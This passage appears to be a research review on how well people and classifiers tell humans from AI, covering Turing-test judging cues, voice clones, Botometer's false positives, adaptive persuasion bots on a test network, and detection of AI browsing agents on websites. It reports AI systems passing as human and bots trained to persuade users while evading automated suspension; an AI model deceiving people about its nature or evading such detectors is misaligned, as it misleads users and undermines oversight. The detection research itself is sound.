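Judges rarely test a stranger's knowledge. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, most made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to pick as the human the partner who made small typing mistakes, didn't know something, or answered directly without sounding formal. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, which reports an earlier experiment with ELIZA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, likewise found that judges relied more on style and on social and emotional qualities than on intelligence in the traditional sense.

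Some of these cues work when a model writes in its usual way. Zhao and colleagues found that typos pointed to a human, while dense punctuation and repetition pointed to GPT-5. In the group chats, people made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the models. Judges found the model that misspelled the most words hardest to identify and the one that misspelled the fewest easiest.

But instructions to an AI can make a cue misleading. In the Finnish test, the prompt included instructions to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and everyday expressions. Judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges. They were right in two, undecided in six and wrong in 15.

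One judge asked two conversation partners, a human and a model, what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The model advised worrying less about what others thought, and the human recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge mistook the model for the human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

Judging by language was the least reliable way to identify ChatGPT 5.2, although it had been the most reliable approach in older imitation games, where a person pretended to belong to a group such as another ethnic community. Segersven and Henttonen scored each approach by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts.

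| What the judge relied on | Exchanges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | +0.29 |
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a personal life | 73 | +0.14 |
| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |

The advantage of testing for a model's weaknesses may be due to chance, since it rests on only 24 exchanges. Such tests also go out of date as models improve. Asking about personal matters worked better than judging the language, but judges who asked about them were less confident in their final verdicts than those who did not, so people's confidence is a poor guide to which of their methods work.

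Length has also become a less reliable cue. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote longer responses than people did, and judges correctly used this to tell them apart. With GPT-5, the difference had mostly disappeared. Some of the best judges in the Reddit experiment still complained that the AI comments were too long, although the models had instructions to match the human word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the comments seemed long because they said less in the same number of words. About half of those judges mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, which may have been more useful.

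### Voices

Most of the voice experiments used recordings, so listeners could not interrupt or ask questions. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played single sentences to three groups of 50 British listeners. Some of the sentences were recordings of real people, and others used generic AI voices or clones, which imitate a particular person and here needed only about four minutes of that person's speech. Listeners could tell the generic voices from real ones fairly well, but they could barely distinguish the clones from real voices.

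Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, which left listeners with fewer signs of a real speaker than they would have on the telephone. This may have increased both kinds of mistake, but other work on clones gives broadly similar rates. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) summarises a 2025 study with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. They also judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, so a clone can pass as someone the listener knows. Lavan and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, which also mixed clones with real voices, listeners accepted only 67% of the real voices as human.

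Keeping up a conversation is harder for a machine than reading a sentence aloud. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking for 20 to 60 seconds with nine speech systems available in 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then asked 397 people to listen to these recordings and to conversations between humans, and judge whether the second speaker was a person. Li and colleagues favoured the machines by often asking them to play a human role, discarding recordings in which they said they were AI, and evening out the pauses. Even so, listeners took the systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time.

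The systems' words made sense and fit the conversation, but their delivery marked them as machines. They had regular rhythms, little emotion, and few breaths or filler words, and they agreed and thanked too much. When Li and colleagues used text-to-speech software to voice scripted dialogues, partly adapted from real conversations, listeners took 36% of them for human. These results may overstate how well listeners can detect machines now, because newer speech systems could have fixed some of the faults.

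In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans the openings of 16 invented scam calls about matters such as bank fraud and unpaid tax. Two human speakers and two AI voices read the same scripts, which included "um" and "uh". The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI recordings and "AI" for five of the eight human recordings.

Bhatti and colleagues report an accuracy of 37.5%, well below chance, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. Their results for individual recordings imply that at least 147 of the 352 answers were definite mistakes, so accuracy without the "unsure" answers would be between 37.5% and 47%. That is still poor, but it may be no worse than guessing. The human speakers were also reading a script aloud, which can make anyone sound artificial, although many real callers read from scripts too.

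| Experiment | AI voices taken for human | Real voices taken for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI voices and real voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 41% | 19% |
| Clones and real voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 58% | 38% |
| All three together (Lavan and colleagues) | 39% of generic voices, 70% of clones | 28% |
| Short conversations (Li and colleagues) | 7–31%, depending on the system | 13% in English, 30% in Chinese |
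| Scam-call openings (Bhatti and colleagues) | At least 43% | At least 40% |

The cues that mislead people in speech resemble those that mislead them in text. Listeners in Bhatti's study took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human, and smooth or monotonous speech as a sign of AI. These cues misled them because the AI recordings also contained filler words and some human speakers sounded flat.

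Listeners may also hear differences between real and synthetic speech without recognising which is which. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that they thought were synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech, yet they rated it differently from real speech on qualities such as expressiveness and mechanicalness.

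### Whether time, common ground or practice helps

More time does not clearly help people judge. GPT-5 did worse in fifteen minutes than GPT-4.5 had done in five, but both the model and the time limit had changed. LLaMa played in both versions and won 56% of the time in each. ELIZA fell from 23% to 17%, so extra time may help people spot a crude program. The long Finnish games ended close to an even split. In the Reddit experiment, people did best with discussions of eight comments and were close to guessing at 16, perhaps because they lost concentration, but Bouleimen and colleagues found no significant overall effect of length.

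Common ground may help a little. The San Diego students did slightly better than the Prolific participants, and the San Diego study suggests this was because they could test each other on campus details. A shared nationality was not enough in Finland, perhaps because it gave people little to ask about that a model wouldn't know. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. A narrow shared experience may therefore help more than a shared language, but people rarely have one with a stranger.

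The evidence on practice is better, though it does not prove cause and effect. In Li and colleagues' voice experiment, the people most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. Age was also related to accuracy and may explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's response, but not the human one. With GPT-4, chatbot use made no clear difference to either task. Familiarity may teach people what a chatbot sounds like without making them better at recognising a person.

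General security training seems to do little to prevent these mistakes. About 41% of Bhatti's listeners had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme, and they misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 recordings, compared with 10 for the whole group. With only 22 listeners in total, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Such programmes may also teach people to recognise scams without covering synthetic voices.

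### People who are not looking for a machine

The judges in all these experiments knew they might be dealing with a machine, so their verdicts don't show how often they would have considered that possibility unprompted.

Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate how trustworthy each voice sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, before telling them that some of the voices were artificial. The generic AI voices averaged 57.9 and the real ones 53.8. Clones and real voices did not differ significantly. So people who had no reason to be suspicious did not find the artificial voices less trustworthy, even the generic ones that they could later identify fairly often. However, the ratings don't measure whether listeners thought a voice was human, and some listeners may have noticed something odd without rating the voice lower.

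Listeners' doubt about real voices also depends on the other voices they hear. In experiments, one group heard 40 recordings of real people alongside generic AI voices and accepted 81% of the real voices as human. Another group heard the same 40 recordings alongside AI clones and accepted only 62%. If convincing clones become common on the telephone, real callers could face more suspicion. It is unclear whether that would happen outside a laboratory, where people hear one caller at a time and often have a number, a name or a reason for the call to help them judge.

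Erscoi and Kinnunen varied the instructions, mood and labels that came with their recordings, and found no overall effect on accuracy. But their listeners were already trying to detect synthetic speech, so the study did not test what would make an unsuspecting listener start checking for it.

A better test would give people an ordinary task, such as arranging a sale or discussing a film with a stranger, and record who suggests, without being asked, that their partner might be a machine. It would include both human and AI partners, so that it could count false accusations. It would also measure private suspicion separately from what people do about it. A laboratory judge can call a stranger a bot without consequences, but someone who says it to a customer or a new colleague risks insulting a real person and may keep quiet.

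## How often social media accounts are misjudged

Judgments about whether a social media account is a bot are unreliable, even though the person judging can look through months or years of activity instead of relying on one conversation. Botometer, the classifier social scientists have used most, flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in 2018 and 0.4% a year later. In an experiment published in 2026, users of a test network missed nearly half its bots and reported 35 people as bots.

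### How an account classifier works

Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It measures how closely a Twitter account resembles known bots on more than a thousand features (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). These include the account's age, the rate and timing of its tweets, its contacts, and the grammar and sentiment of its posts. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, turns these measurements into a score from 0 (most like the human accounts it was trained on) to 1 (most like the bots).

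The score can only be as accurate as the labels on those accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that the training data in 2019 contained 57,155 accounts labelled "bot" and 30,853 labelled "human". The largest group of "bots" consisted of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the people who collected them had never claimed they were automated.

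Botometer has no official cutoff score for classifying an account as a bot. In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*, Botometer's maintainer, Kai-Cheng Yang, advised against setting "some arbitrary threshold score". Researchers who count bots have to choose one, most often 0.5, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) found a cutoff of 0.43 in one prominent study and 0.76 in another. When Elon Musk's team used Botometer to estimate that 33% of Twitter's "visible accounts" were false or spam, Yang told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything".

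### The dispute over Botometer's false positives

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser ran the third version of Botometer every day for three months in 2019 on 4,134 accounts. The accounts belonged to German and American politicians, to bots, most of them openly identified as bots, and to people and bots that Botometer's makers had labelled. The researchers weighted the results to represent a population with 15% bots.

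At a cutoff of 0.76, Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were human. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would have caught 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and flagged about 2,100 of the 85,000 humans, a false positive rate of only 2.5%. When the humans were German politicians, it missed about 90% of the bots, and 76% of the accounts it flagged were human.

An account's classification could also change from one day to the next. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected English-language bots and 7% of the German politicians had scores on both sides of the cutoff.

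Gallwitz and Kreil began with people whose humanity nobody doubted.

| Accounts | Date | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 35.9% |

They suspect that Botometer mistook far fewer members of Congress for bots in 2019 because its makers had added the members to its training data as examples of humans. Botometer also misclassified 61% of the bots in one public collection as human.

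Famous people are unusual Twitter users, so Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged in ordinary research. An earlier study had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots in 2017. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the estimate in 2019 with the same cutoff, they got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a near-maximum score, and many others had long been inactive.

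They also obtained the list of flagged accounts from a study of vaccine tweets, in which Botometer had classified 3.9% of about 5 million accounts as bots. Of the 121 flagged accounts they could inspect, 116 showed no sign of automation. These included paediatricians, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some automation, for purposes such as advertising research jobs, and none of the five was spreading criticism of vaccines.

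Almost every flag was wrong in both samples, but the false positive rates differed greatly. If the inspected accounts were typical, Botometer flagged about half of the humans who followed German parties and just under 4% of those who tweeted about vaccines. Everyone in the vaccine study had posted recently, which excluded the dormant accounts that Botometer handled badly. A false positive rate measured on one group of users can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for another.

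Gallwitz and Kreil also had a theoretical objection. An ideal classifier calls an account with features $x$ a bot when

$$p(\text{bot})\,p(x \mid \text{bot}) > \bigl(1-p(\text{bot})\bigr)\,p(x \mid \text{human}).$$

Here $p(\text{bot})$ is the base rate, which is what someone counting bots is trying to find out. Moving the cutoff has the same effect as assuming a different base rate, so a researcher who expects many bots can choose a low cutoff and then find many. Even the 15% base rate that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser assumed came from an earlier version of Botometer.

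Researchers can avoid this circularity if they have precise error rates. If a classifier has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, and it flags a share $s$ of all accounts, the base rate is $(s-f)/(r-f)$. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's simulation, Botometer flags 5.1% of accounts, and the formula gives the correct base rate of 15%. If the false positive rate were 3.5% instead of 2.5%, the same share of flagged accounts would imply a base rate of about 10%.

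Cresci, Yang and colleagues, including two of Botometer's makers, replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They count any wholly or partly automated account as a bot, and argue that critics should test a detector against the definition it uses. Staff often run politicians' and laureates' accounts with special software, so these accounts are a poor test of how Botometer treats ordinary users. Cresci and colleagues also point out that Gallwitz and Kreil used a different model from the one in the original German study, which could explain the jump from 9.9% to 51.8%.

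That is a good objection to the comparison between the two years, but it doesn't mean the 109 flagged accounts were bots. Under the wider definition, Botometer would be right about the five partly automated vaccine accounts but still wrong about the other 116. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already checked whether automation explained their false positives. Of 27 flagged politicians, one had linked a Facebook account so that its posts also appeared on Twitter, and most of the others were inactive.

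The critics inspect accounts by hand, and a person doing this will mistake a bot for a human if it imitates people well enough, so finding no bots among 109 accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. Some accounts are also not clearly one or the other. Botometer's makers wrote that they had observed "a broad spectrum of behaviors mixing the characteristics of bots and people" (Nieman Lab, *How many bots are on Twitter?*, 2022). Both camps agree that researchers should check a sample of the verdicts by hand before publishing a count.

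The fourth version of Botometer separated bots from humans almost perfectly in laboratory tests. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that it was better, but thought it still had too little training data in languages other than English. Twitter then restricted access to its data in 2023, and Botometer stopped scoring live accounts. Its successor, Botometer X, is an archive whose scores are based on data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API* from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to the university's *Botometer Pro Api*. But they can no longer get a score for a new account just by entering its name, as they could in 2022.

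### Adaptive bots on a test platform

The arguments about Botometer continued partly because nobody knew for certain which accounts were bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which this was known. The experiment ran on DartPost, a private network built to resemble a real one, with 80 bots and 225 human accounts belonging to Americans recruited online. The bots promoted favourable views of a wealth tax, genetically modified food, a health insurance policy and the US government's response to COVID-19. The software behind them had learned by trial and error to win people over without getting suspended by an automated detector.

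The experiment lasted five days, and 86 of the 225 people took an active part. At the end of each day they named the accounts they suspected. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, but nobody told them whether they had been right.

Participants reported 77 of the 305 accounts, of which 42 were bots and 35 were people. Of the 228 accounts that no one reported, 38 were bots. As a group, participants therefore missed 47.5% of the bots and wrongly reported 15.6% of the people.

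La Gatta and colleagues say they assessed the crowd on all 305 accounts, but their precision and accuracy figures only fit a test on the 80 bots and the 86 active participants. In that test, the crowd reported 31 of the 86 participants as bots. That is a false positive rate of 36%, more than twice the 15.6% for all 225 people. The other four people the crowd reported were presumably among the 139 who did little or nothing on the site.

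The table compares the crowd with automated detectors. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply that the detectors without retraining were tested on 76 human accounts and the other methods on 86.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Humans judged to be bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one report enough | 0.575 | 0.525 | 31 of 86 (36%) |
| Crowd, better reporters count for more | 0.672 | 0.513 | 20 of 86 (23%) |
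| BotBuster, without retraining | 0.564 | 0.600 | 37 of 76 (49%) |
| RFS, without retraining | 0.491 | 0.650 | 54 of 76 (71%) |
| Mistral 24B language model, without retraining | 0.513 | 0.950 | 72 of 76 (95%) |
| Best combination of retrained detectors | 0.831 | 0.675 | 11 of 86 (13%) |
| The same kind of combination plus human reports | 0.871 | 0.675 | 8 of 86 (9%) |

BotBuster and RFS judge accounts by behaviour and profile data, and the versions in the table were trained on a public set of Twitter accounts. Neither worked well on an unfamiliar network. RFS may also have been at a disadvantage because DartPost used the same method to police the site, and the bots' software lost points whenever a bot was suspended. The Mistral model labelled nearly all accounts as bots, so it the caught nearly every actual bot.

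Requiring at least three reports before calling an account a bot raised precision to 0.666 but lowered recall to 0.325. Even among accounts with five or more reports, 39% were still human. Giving more weight to better reporters worked better, but La Gatta and colleagues calculated the weights from those reporters' performance in the same experiment. A platform would have to identify good reporters from earlier cases, so the benefit could be smaller.

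Most of the improvement in the combined system's headline score came from retraining the detectors on other accounts from the experiment, not from human reports. The retraining fitted the detectors to these particular bots and people, and a platform facing a new campaign would not have correctly labelled examples of it to train on. Once the detectors were retrained, adding human reports prevented about three more people from being mistaken for bots and caught no more bots.

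Nearly half of the accounts in these tests were bots. Twitter said in 2022 that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake or spam. If 5% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, the precision of the best combination would fall from 87% to about 28%, and that of the weighted crowd to about 10%. A platform that suspended every flagged account would then mostly suspend people. It could instead ask for more evidence, such as a liveness check (a test, usually by camera, that a living person is present).

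Older participants and native English speakers did better in La Gatta and colleagues' study, which measured performance with the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. The 25 participants aged 35 or over scored 0.570, and the 61 younger ones scored 0.344. The 49 native English speakers scored 0.516, and the 37 others scored 0.153. Native speakers may have known more about the American political issues the bots discussed. The groups are small and may overlap, so the age and language gaps could each have another cause, and the age gap was only just statistically significant.

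Participants showed no clear improvement over the five days, which is unsurprising given that they got no feedback. Those who liked and followed bots more often were better at identifying them. This may be because they learned from the contact, or because people can only report accounts they have come across.

### Accounts run by language models

An earlier experiment tested accounts that used language models to talk about politics. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) put people and bots together on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They gave the bots ten personas and ran three four-day rounds, with GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. Participants knew that both humans and bots were present, but not how many of each.

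Participants identified other users correctly 42% of the time. If "human" and "bot" were the only possible answers, random guessing would have done better, at about 50%. The figure combines both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show whether participants more often took bots for humans or humans for bots.

The choice of persona affected detection much more than the choice of model. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, two of the least detected personas were women who posted political opinions and were good at organisation and strategy. The researchers had expected Llama 2, the smallest model, to be easy to detect, but in short social media posts it was hard to tell from the others. All three models are now several generations old, so the 42% is not an estimate of how people would do today.

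People also do badly when they see only the thread, as did more than 1,000 participants who tried to tell bot posts from human ones in social media discussions for *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024). The Reddit readers tested by Bouleimen and colleagues often said they could recognize AI comments because they were too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing, but a suitable prompt can change those traits.

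### Whom people suspect

Participants in these experiments knew that bots were present. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied unprompted suspicion using logs of what people typed into Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023. After removing researchers' bulk searches and other automated traffic, Elmas had about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts, and compared these accounts with 19.4 million from a public sample of tweets.

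| | Checked accounts | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| No more than 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median number of tweets | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| Median number of followers | 591 | 154 |
| Name ending in a long string of digits | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tweets mainly in English | 61.8% | 33.7% |

The accounts people checked with Botometer were mostly old and busy, and few had names like John95197683, though people often picture a bot as a new account with such a name. The checked accounts were more likely than others to post about politics, cryptocurrency or something for sale. Fans of K-pop groups, who post a great deal and often repeat themselves, attracted little suspicion. This may reflect who used Botometer as much as what looks suspicious, because English speakers interested in politics may rarely come across K-pop fans.

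Botometer rated most of the checked accounts as more like humans than bots, with a median score of 0.35. About 32% scored 0.2 or less, which users conventionally read as human, and 16.5% scored 0.8 or more. These shares are not error rates, since Botometer misclassifies some accounts and users may check an account more out of curiosity than suspicion. They also don't show whether people's suspicions were better than chance, because there are no scores for similar accounts that nobody checked.

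Suspicion was more informative when several people shared it. The 801 accounts that at least five people checked on the same day had a median score of 0.63, and 28% scored 0.8 or more. But many people can also check the same account for other reasons. The largest group, 217 people, checked Elon Musk's account on 5 August 2022, during the legal fight over how many bots Twitter had. His account had scored 0.30 when someone first checked it.

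Elmas then found that 17.1% of accounts had vanished from the sample of public tweets within roughly three months of a first check, compared with 14.3% of similar accounts that nobody had yet checked. Many of those that vanished had only stopped tweeting. By August 2026, Twitter, now called X, had suspended 22.3% of the 801 accounts that drew a crowd and about 13% of checked accounts overall. The difference remained after Elmas allowed for Botometer score, followers, number of tweets, political content and date.

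So collective suspicion seems to pick up something real, but it may not be automation, because platforms also suspend people for abuse and spam. Nor is an account necessarily human because it hasn't been suspended. The platform had suspended no more than about 23% of accounts at any Botometer score, which could mean that most high scorers were human or that the platform missed many bots.

Botometer also let users say whether they thought an account was a human or a bot. Users answered "human" in 62% of 5,710 responses, and most of their explanations were claims such as that they owned the account or knew its owner. Those who answered "bot" more often mentioned how much the account posted or what it said about politics. Some cited evidence that Botometer could not access, such as scripted private messages. These volunteers are not a representative sample, and anyone can claim to be human.

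### Political bias and "bot" as an insult

Experiments have given mixed results on whether political disagreement makes people more likely to mistake an account for a bot. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) summarises a 2021 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, who showed people Twitter profiles with clear political views. Most participants were no more likely to call an account a bot when they disagreed with it, but those who already knew about social bots or spent more time on social media were. Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that these experienced users might be using the word to express disagreement, so some of their apparent mistakes may not have been sincere judgements.

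Halperin found the same usage in 525 comments about bots on Israeli politicians' Facebook pages before the 2019 election. Commenters used "bot" to belittle right-wing people without suggesting that they were literally automated.

Assenmacher and colleagues traced the change on a much larger scale, using a language model to find more than 9 million accusations in English-language replies on Twitter from 2007 to 2022. The words most closely associated with "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine" until 2016, and "troll", "idiot" and "moron" from 2017. Early accusations often followed repetitive messages, such as automatic good-morning greetings and companies' standard replies to complaints. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about political subjects such as vaccination, Donald Trump and Scottish independence.

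The kinds of accounts being accused also changed over time. Assenmacher and colleagues collected Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. Scores were high for accounts accused before 2017 and much lower for those accused later. In the later years, the number of people accusing an account was almost unrelated to its score (a correlation of 0.08). The comparison excludes accounts that Twitter had already removed, so it probably misses some correct accusations.

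In 2,670 exchanges between Americans after 2016, most accusers leaned left and most of the people they accused leaned right. Left-leaning users also called one another bots fairly often, while right-leaning users rarely did. This does not show that the left made more false accusations, because more left-leaning users may have taken part in these arguments, or more of the actual bots may have supported the right. To measure partisan bias in mistakes, researchers would need to know which of the accused were human and how often each side encountered human and bot accounts.

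Assenmacher and colleagues warn against using public accusations to train bot detectors. La Gatta and colleagues found that their participants' reports could be useful for training. The reports raised one detector's F1 score by 20% on the fourth day, although the same detector got worse on the second and third. Participants reported accounts privately, could earn money for being right, and had less influence if their other reports were poor. These conditions don't apply when someone publicly calls a stranger a bot during an argument about an election.

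## How often websites misjudge their visitors

A website usually has to judge a visitor within seconds, without the months of posts that a social media account provides. In experiments, classifiers trained on recordings of people and AI agents told the two apart almost perfectly, but the ready-made defences available to site owners were often much worse at catching agents. These experiments are weak evidence of how often sites mistake people for machines, because they included only a few people, who were much alike.

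### The signals a site can use

A site receives some evidence about a visitor before the page loads. The visitor's IP address shows whether the connection comes from, say, a home broadband provider or a data centre, and reputation services keep lists of addresses with a history of abuse. When the visitor's software then sets up an encrypted connection, the encryption options it offers form a "TLS fingerprint" (TLS is the encryption protocol), which often reveals the type of browser or program. Once the page loads, the site can read the browser fingerprint and record the behavioural fingerprint as the visitor types, scrolls and clicks. If the site is still unsure, it can issue a challenge.

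*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* compared everything on this list except behaviour. In early 2026, the researchers sent six agents and six simpler tools to decoy websites, and visited the same sites themselves from two Linux computers. They trained classifiers to identify the source of 1,370 visits, leaving out the crudest scrapers.

| Evidence | Visits attributed to the right source |
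|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint | 45% |
| IP address | 60% |
| IP address and TLS fingerprint | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
| All three | 99% |

Most of these errors may not involve a person, because the classifier also had to identify the specific agent or tool. When it used only the browser fingerprint, the only notable confusion was between two modes of the same agent.

Network evidence was least useful for identifying agents that ran on the researchers' own computers. Those agents shared the human visitors' IP addresses and often their TLS fingerprint. Agents running in a company's cloud were easier to recognise, though not always by their addresses. A reputation service placed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses in data centres but only 1% of those used by Skyvern, another cloud agent.

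Behavioural data takes longer to collect. When Wang and colleagues tested their detector on the first seconds and minutes of each session, its score levelled off after about three minutes using behaviour alone, and after about one minute when it also had the browser fingerprint. A website could use such a detector in time to stop a purchase, but not to decide whether to show a visitor the first page.

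### How often agents pass as people

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. Seven browsing agents each made 1,000 visits to a decoy site, where they booked flights, shopped and replied to a forum thread. 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 sessions. The team trained classifiers to sort the sessions into eight classes, one for humans and one for each agent.

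The classifier had an average F1 score of 0.82 when it used only the browser fingerprint, 0.999 when it used only behaviour, and 1 when it used both. Three agents that ran on the same Mac had identical browser fingerprints, so the classifier attributed them all to the one that most often produced that fingerprint. This lowered the fingerprint score, so 0.82 does not mean that nearly a fifth of the people looked like machines.

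No student shared a browser fingerprint with an agent, but that may only be because the students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the laboratory's computers or in the cloud. The agents' fingerprints mostly described the machine they ran on, including its screen size and number of processor cores. Someone with the same model of MacBook might have matched them. Wang and colleagues warn that such overlaps could occur in practice.

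Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of these agents. They also stopped some requests from servers run by the makers of three others, but those three agents still finished their tasks. The comparison with Cloudflare favors the laboratory detector, which was trained on these agents and this site, whereas Cloudflare has to protect sites of every kind. Wang and colleagues did not test Cloudflare's paid service or measure how many people the free controls would have turned away.

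Choudhary and colleagues show how much the choice of classifier can matter. Of their four human-or-bot classifiers, three let many agents through and one caught them all.

| Classifier | Agents taken for humans |
|---|---|
| MLP (a simple neural network) | 39.1% |
| SAINT (a transformer for tabular data) | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost (decision trees trained in sequence) | 0% |

A site owner could not have predicted this result from how well each model separated people from ordinary bots. The two neural networks also classified the agents with low confidence, giving them an average bot probability of 0.633 against a threshold of 0.5.

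XGBoost's result is hard to trust mainly because nobody had trained it to detect agents, so a change in the agents' software could have made it fail without warning. Choudhary and colleagues call its success coincidental for a different reason, which is that it relied on missing scroll and mouse events instead of something specific to agents. That criticism is not entirely convincing, because their own three-label detectors also relied largely on events that browser automation fails to produce.

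The three-label detectors missed no agents in 30 training runs, each tested on about 154 agent sessions. From one run, Choudhary and colleagues calculate that the true detection rate is probably between 97.6% and 100%. They also pool 22,990 predictions to get a lower limit of 99.98%, but this is too optimistic because they count the same 2,299 sessions ten times. A group of 1,025 of those sessions also apparently includes the ones used to train the detectors.

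### What a perfect score can hide

The false positive rate matters most to a site's human visitors, but an average over eight classes does not reveal it. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their sessions for testing, including about 109 human sessions. A perfect score means that the classifier got all 109 right, but the true false positive rate could still be well above zero, because a sample that small can miss uncommon errors by chance.

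If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a spotless result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 109 sessions, the upper limit on the rate of humans wrongly flagged is about 2.8%. On a site where 1% of visitors are agents, nearly three out of four flagged visitors would be human at that rate, even if the detector caught every agent. If the true rate were zero, every flag would be correct, and the experiment's results are consistent with both rates.

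The limit should probably be higher, because each student contributed about ten sessions and these were not independent. If the researchers divided the sessions at random, nearly every student in the test had also appeared in the training data, using the same computer and typing in the same way. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise these students rather than people in general. Counting the 56 students instead of the sessions raises the limit to about 5%, which applies only to people like them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow group.

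The detector was trained on two of the three tasks and tested on the third to see whether it worked on a task it had never seen.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

When a task was left out of training, behaviour alone became much less reliable for telling students from agents. A real site is likely to involve such unfamiliar tasks. Adding the browser fingerprint restored most of the score. But the same students, agents and computers appeared in training and testing, so the fingerprint may have helped by identifying familiar machines. Estimating the error rate for new visitors would require testing on people and computers that were absent from training, as well as on a new task.

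Choudhary and colleagues' detectors with three labels misjudged between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions, labeling them as conventional bots rather than agents. Because the bots were artificial, the rate depends partly on how closely the researchers made the bots resemble people.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues compared people solving CAPTCHAs with agents doing other tasks, so a detector could have learned to label any session with typing as an agent. To check this, they removed measurements such as typing speed and scrolling. The detectors still caught every agent and labelled no human an agent, but the share of people they mistook for bots rose to as much as 3.4%.

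That check rules out the crudest explanation, but the remaining measurements could still reflect the task rather than who was doing it. One of the most useful was the number of mouse movements per second, which is probably lower for someone reading a long article. None of the people in the study had to read one, so it is unclear how the detector would judge someone who did. The results from Wang and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because their students and agents did the same tasks and their mouse movements still clearly differed.

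### People who look like agents

Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, has built a detector that analyzes short sequences of mouse events, rather like words in a sentence. It is based on the theory that agents move the mouse directly, while people wander and backtrack. Agents' sessions often had gaps of two to three seconds between bursts of mouse activity. Akamai reports that the people it wrongly flagged tended to have opened a page, clicked one link and left.

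Akamai describes these as edge cases and expects better training and more timing data to reduce them. But many people visit a site just to find a phone number or follow a link elsewhere. A site where most visits are like that could have a much higher false positive rate than one where people stay to browse, even with the same detector.

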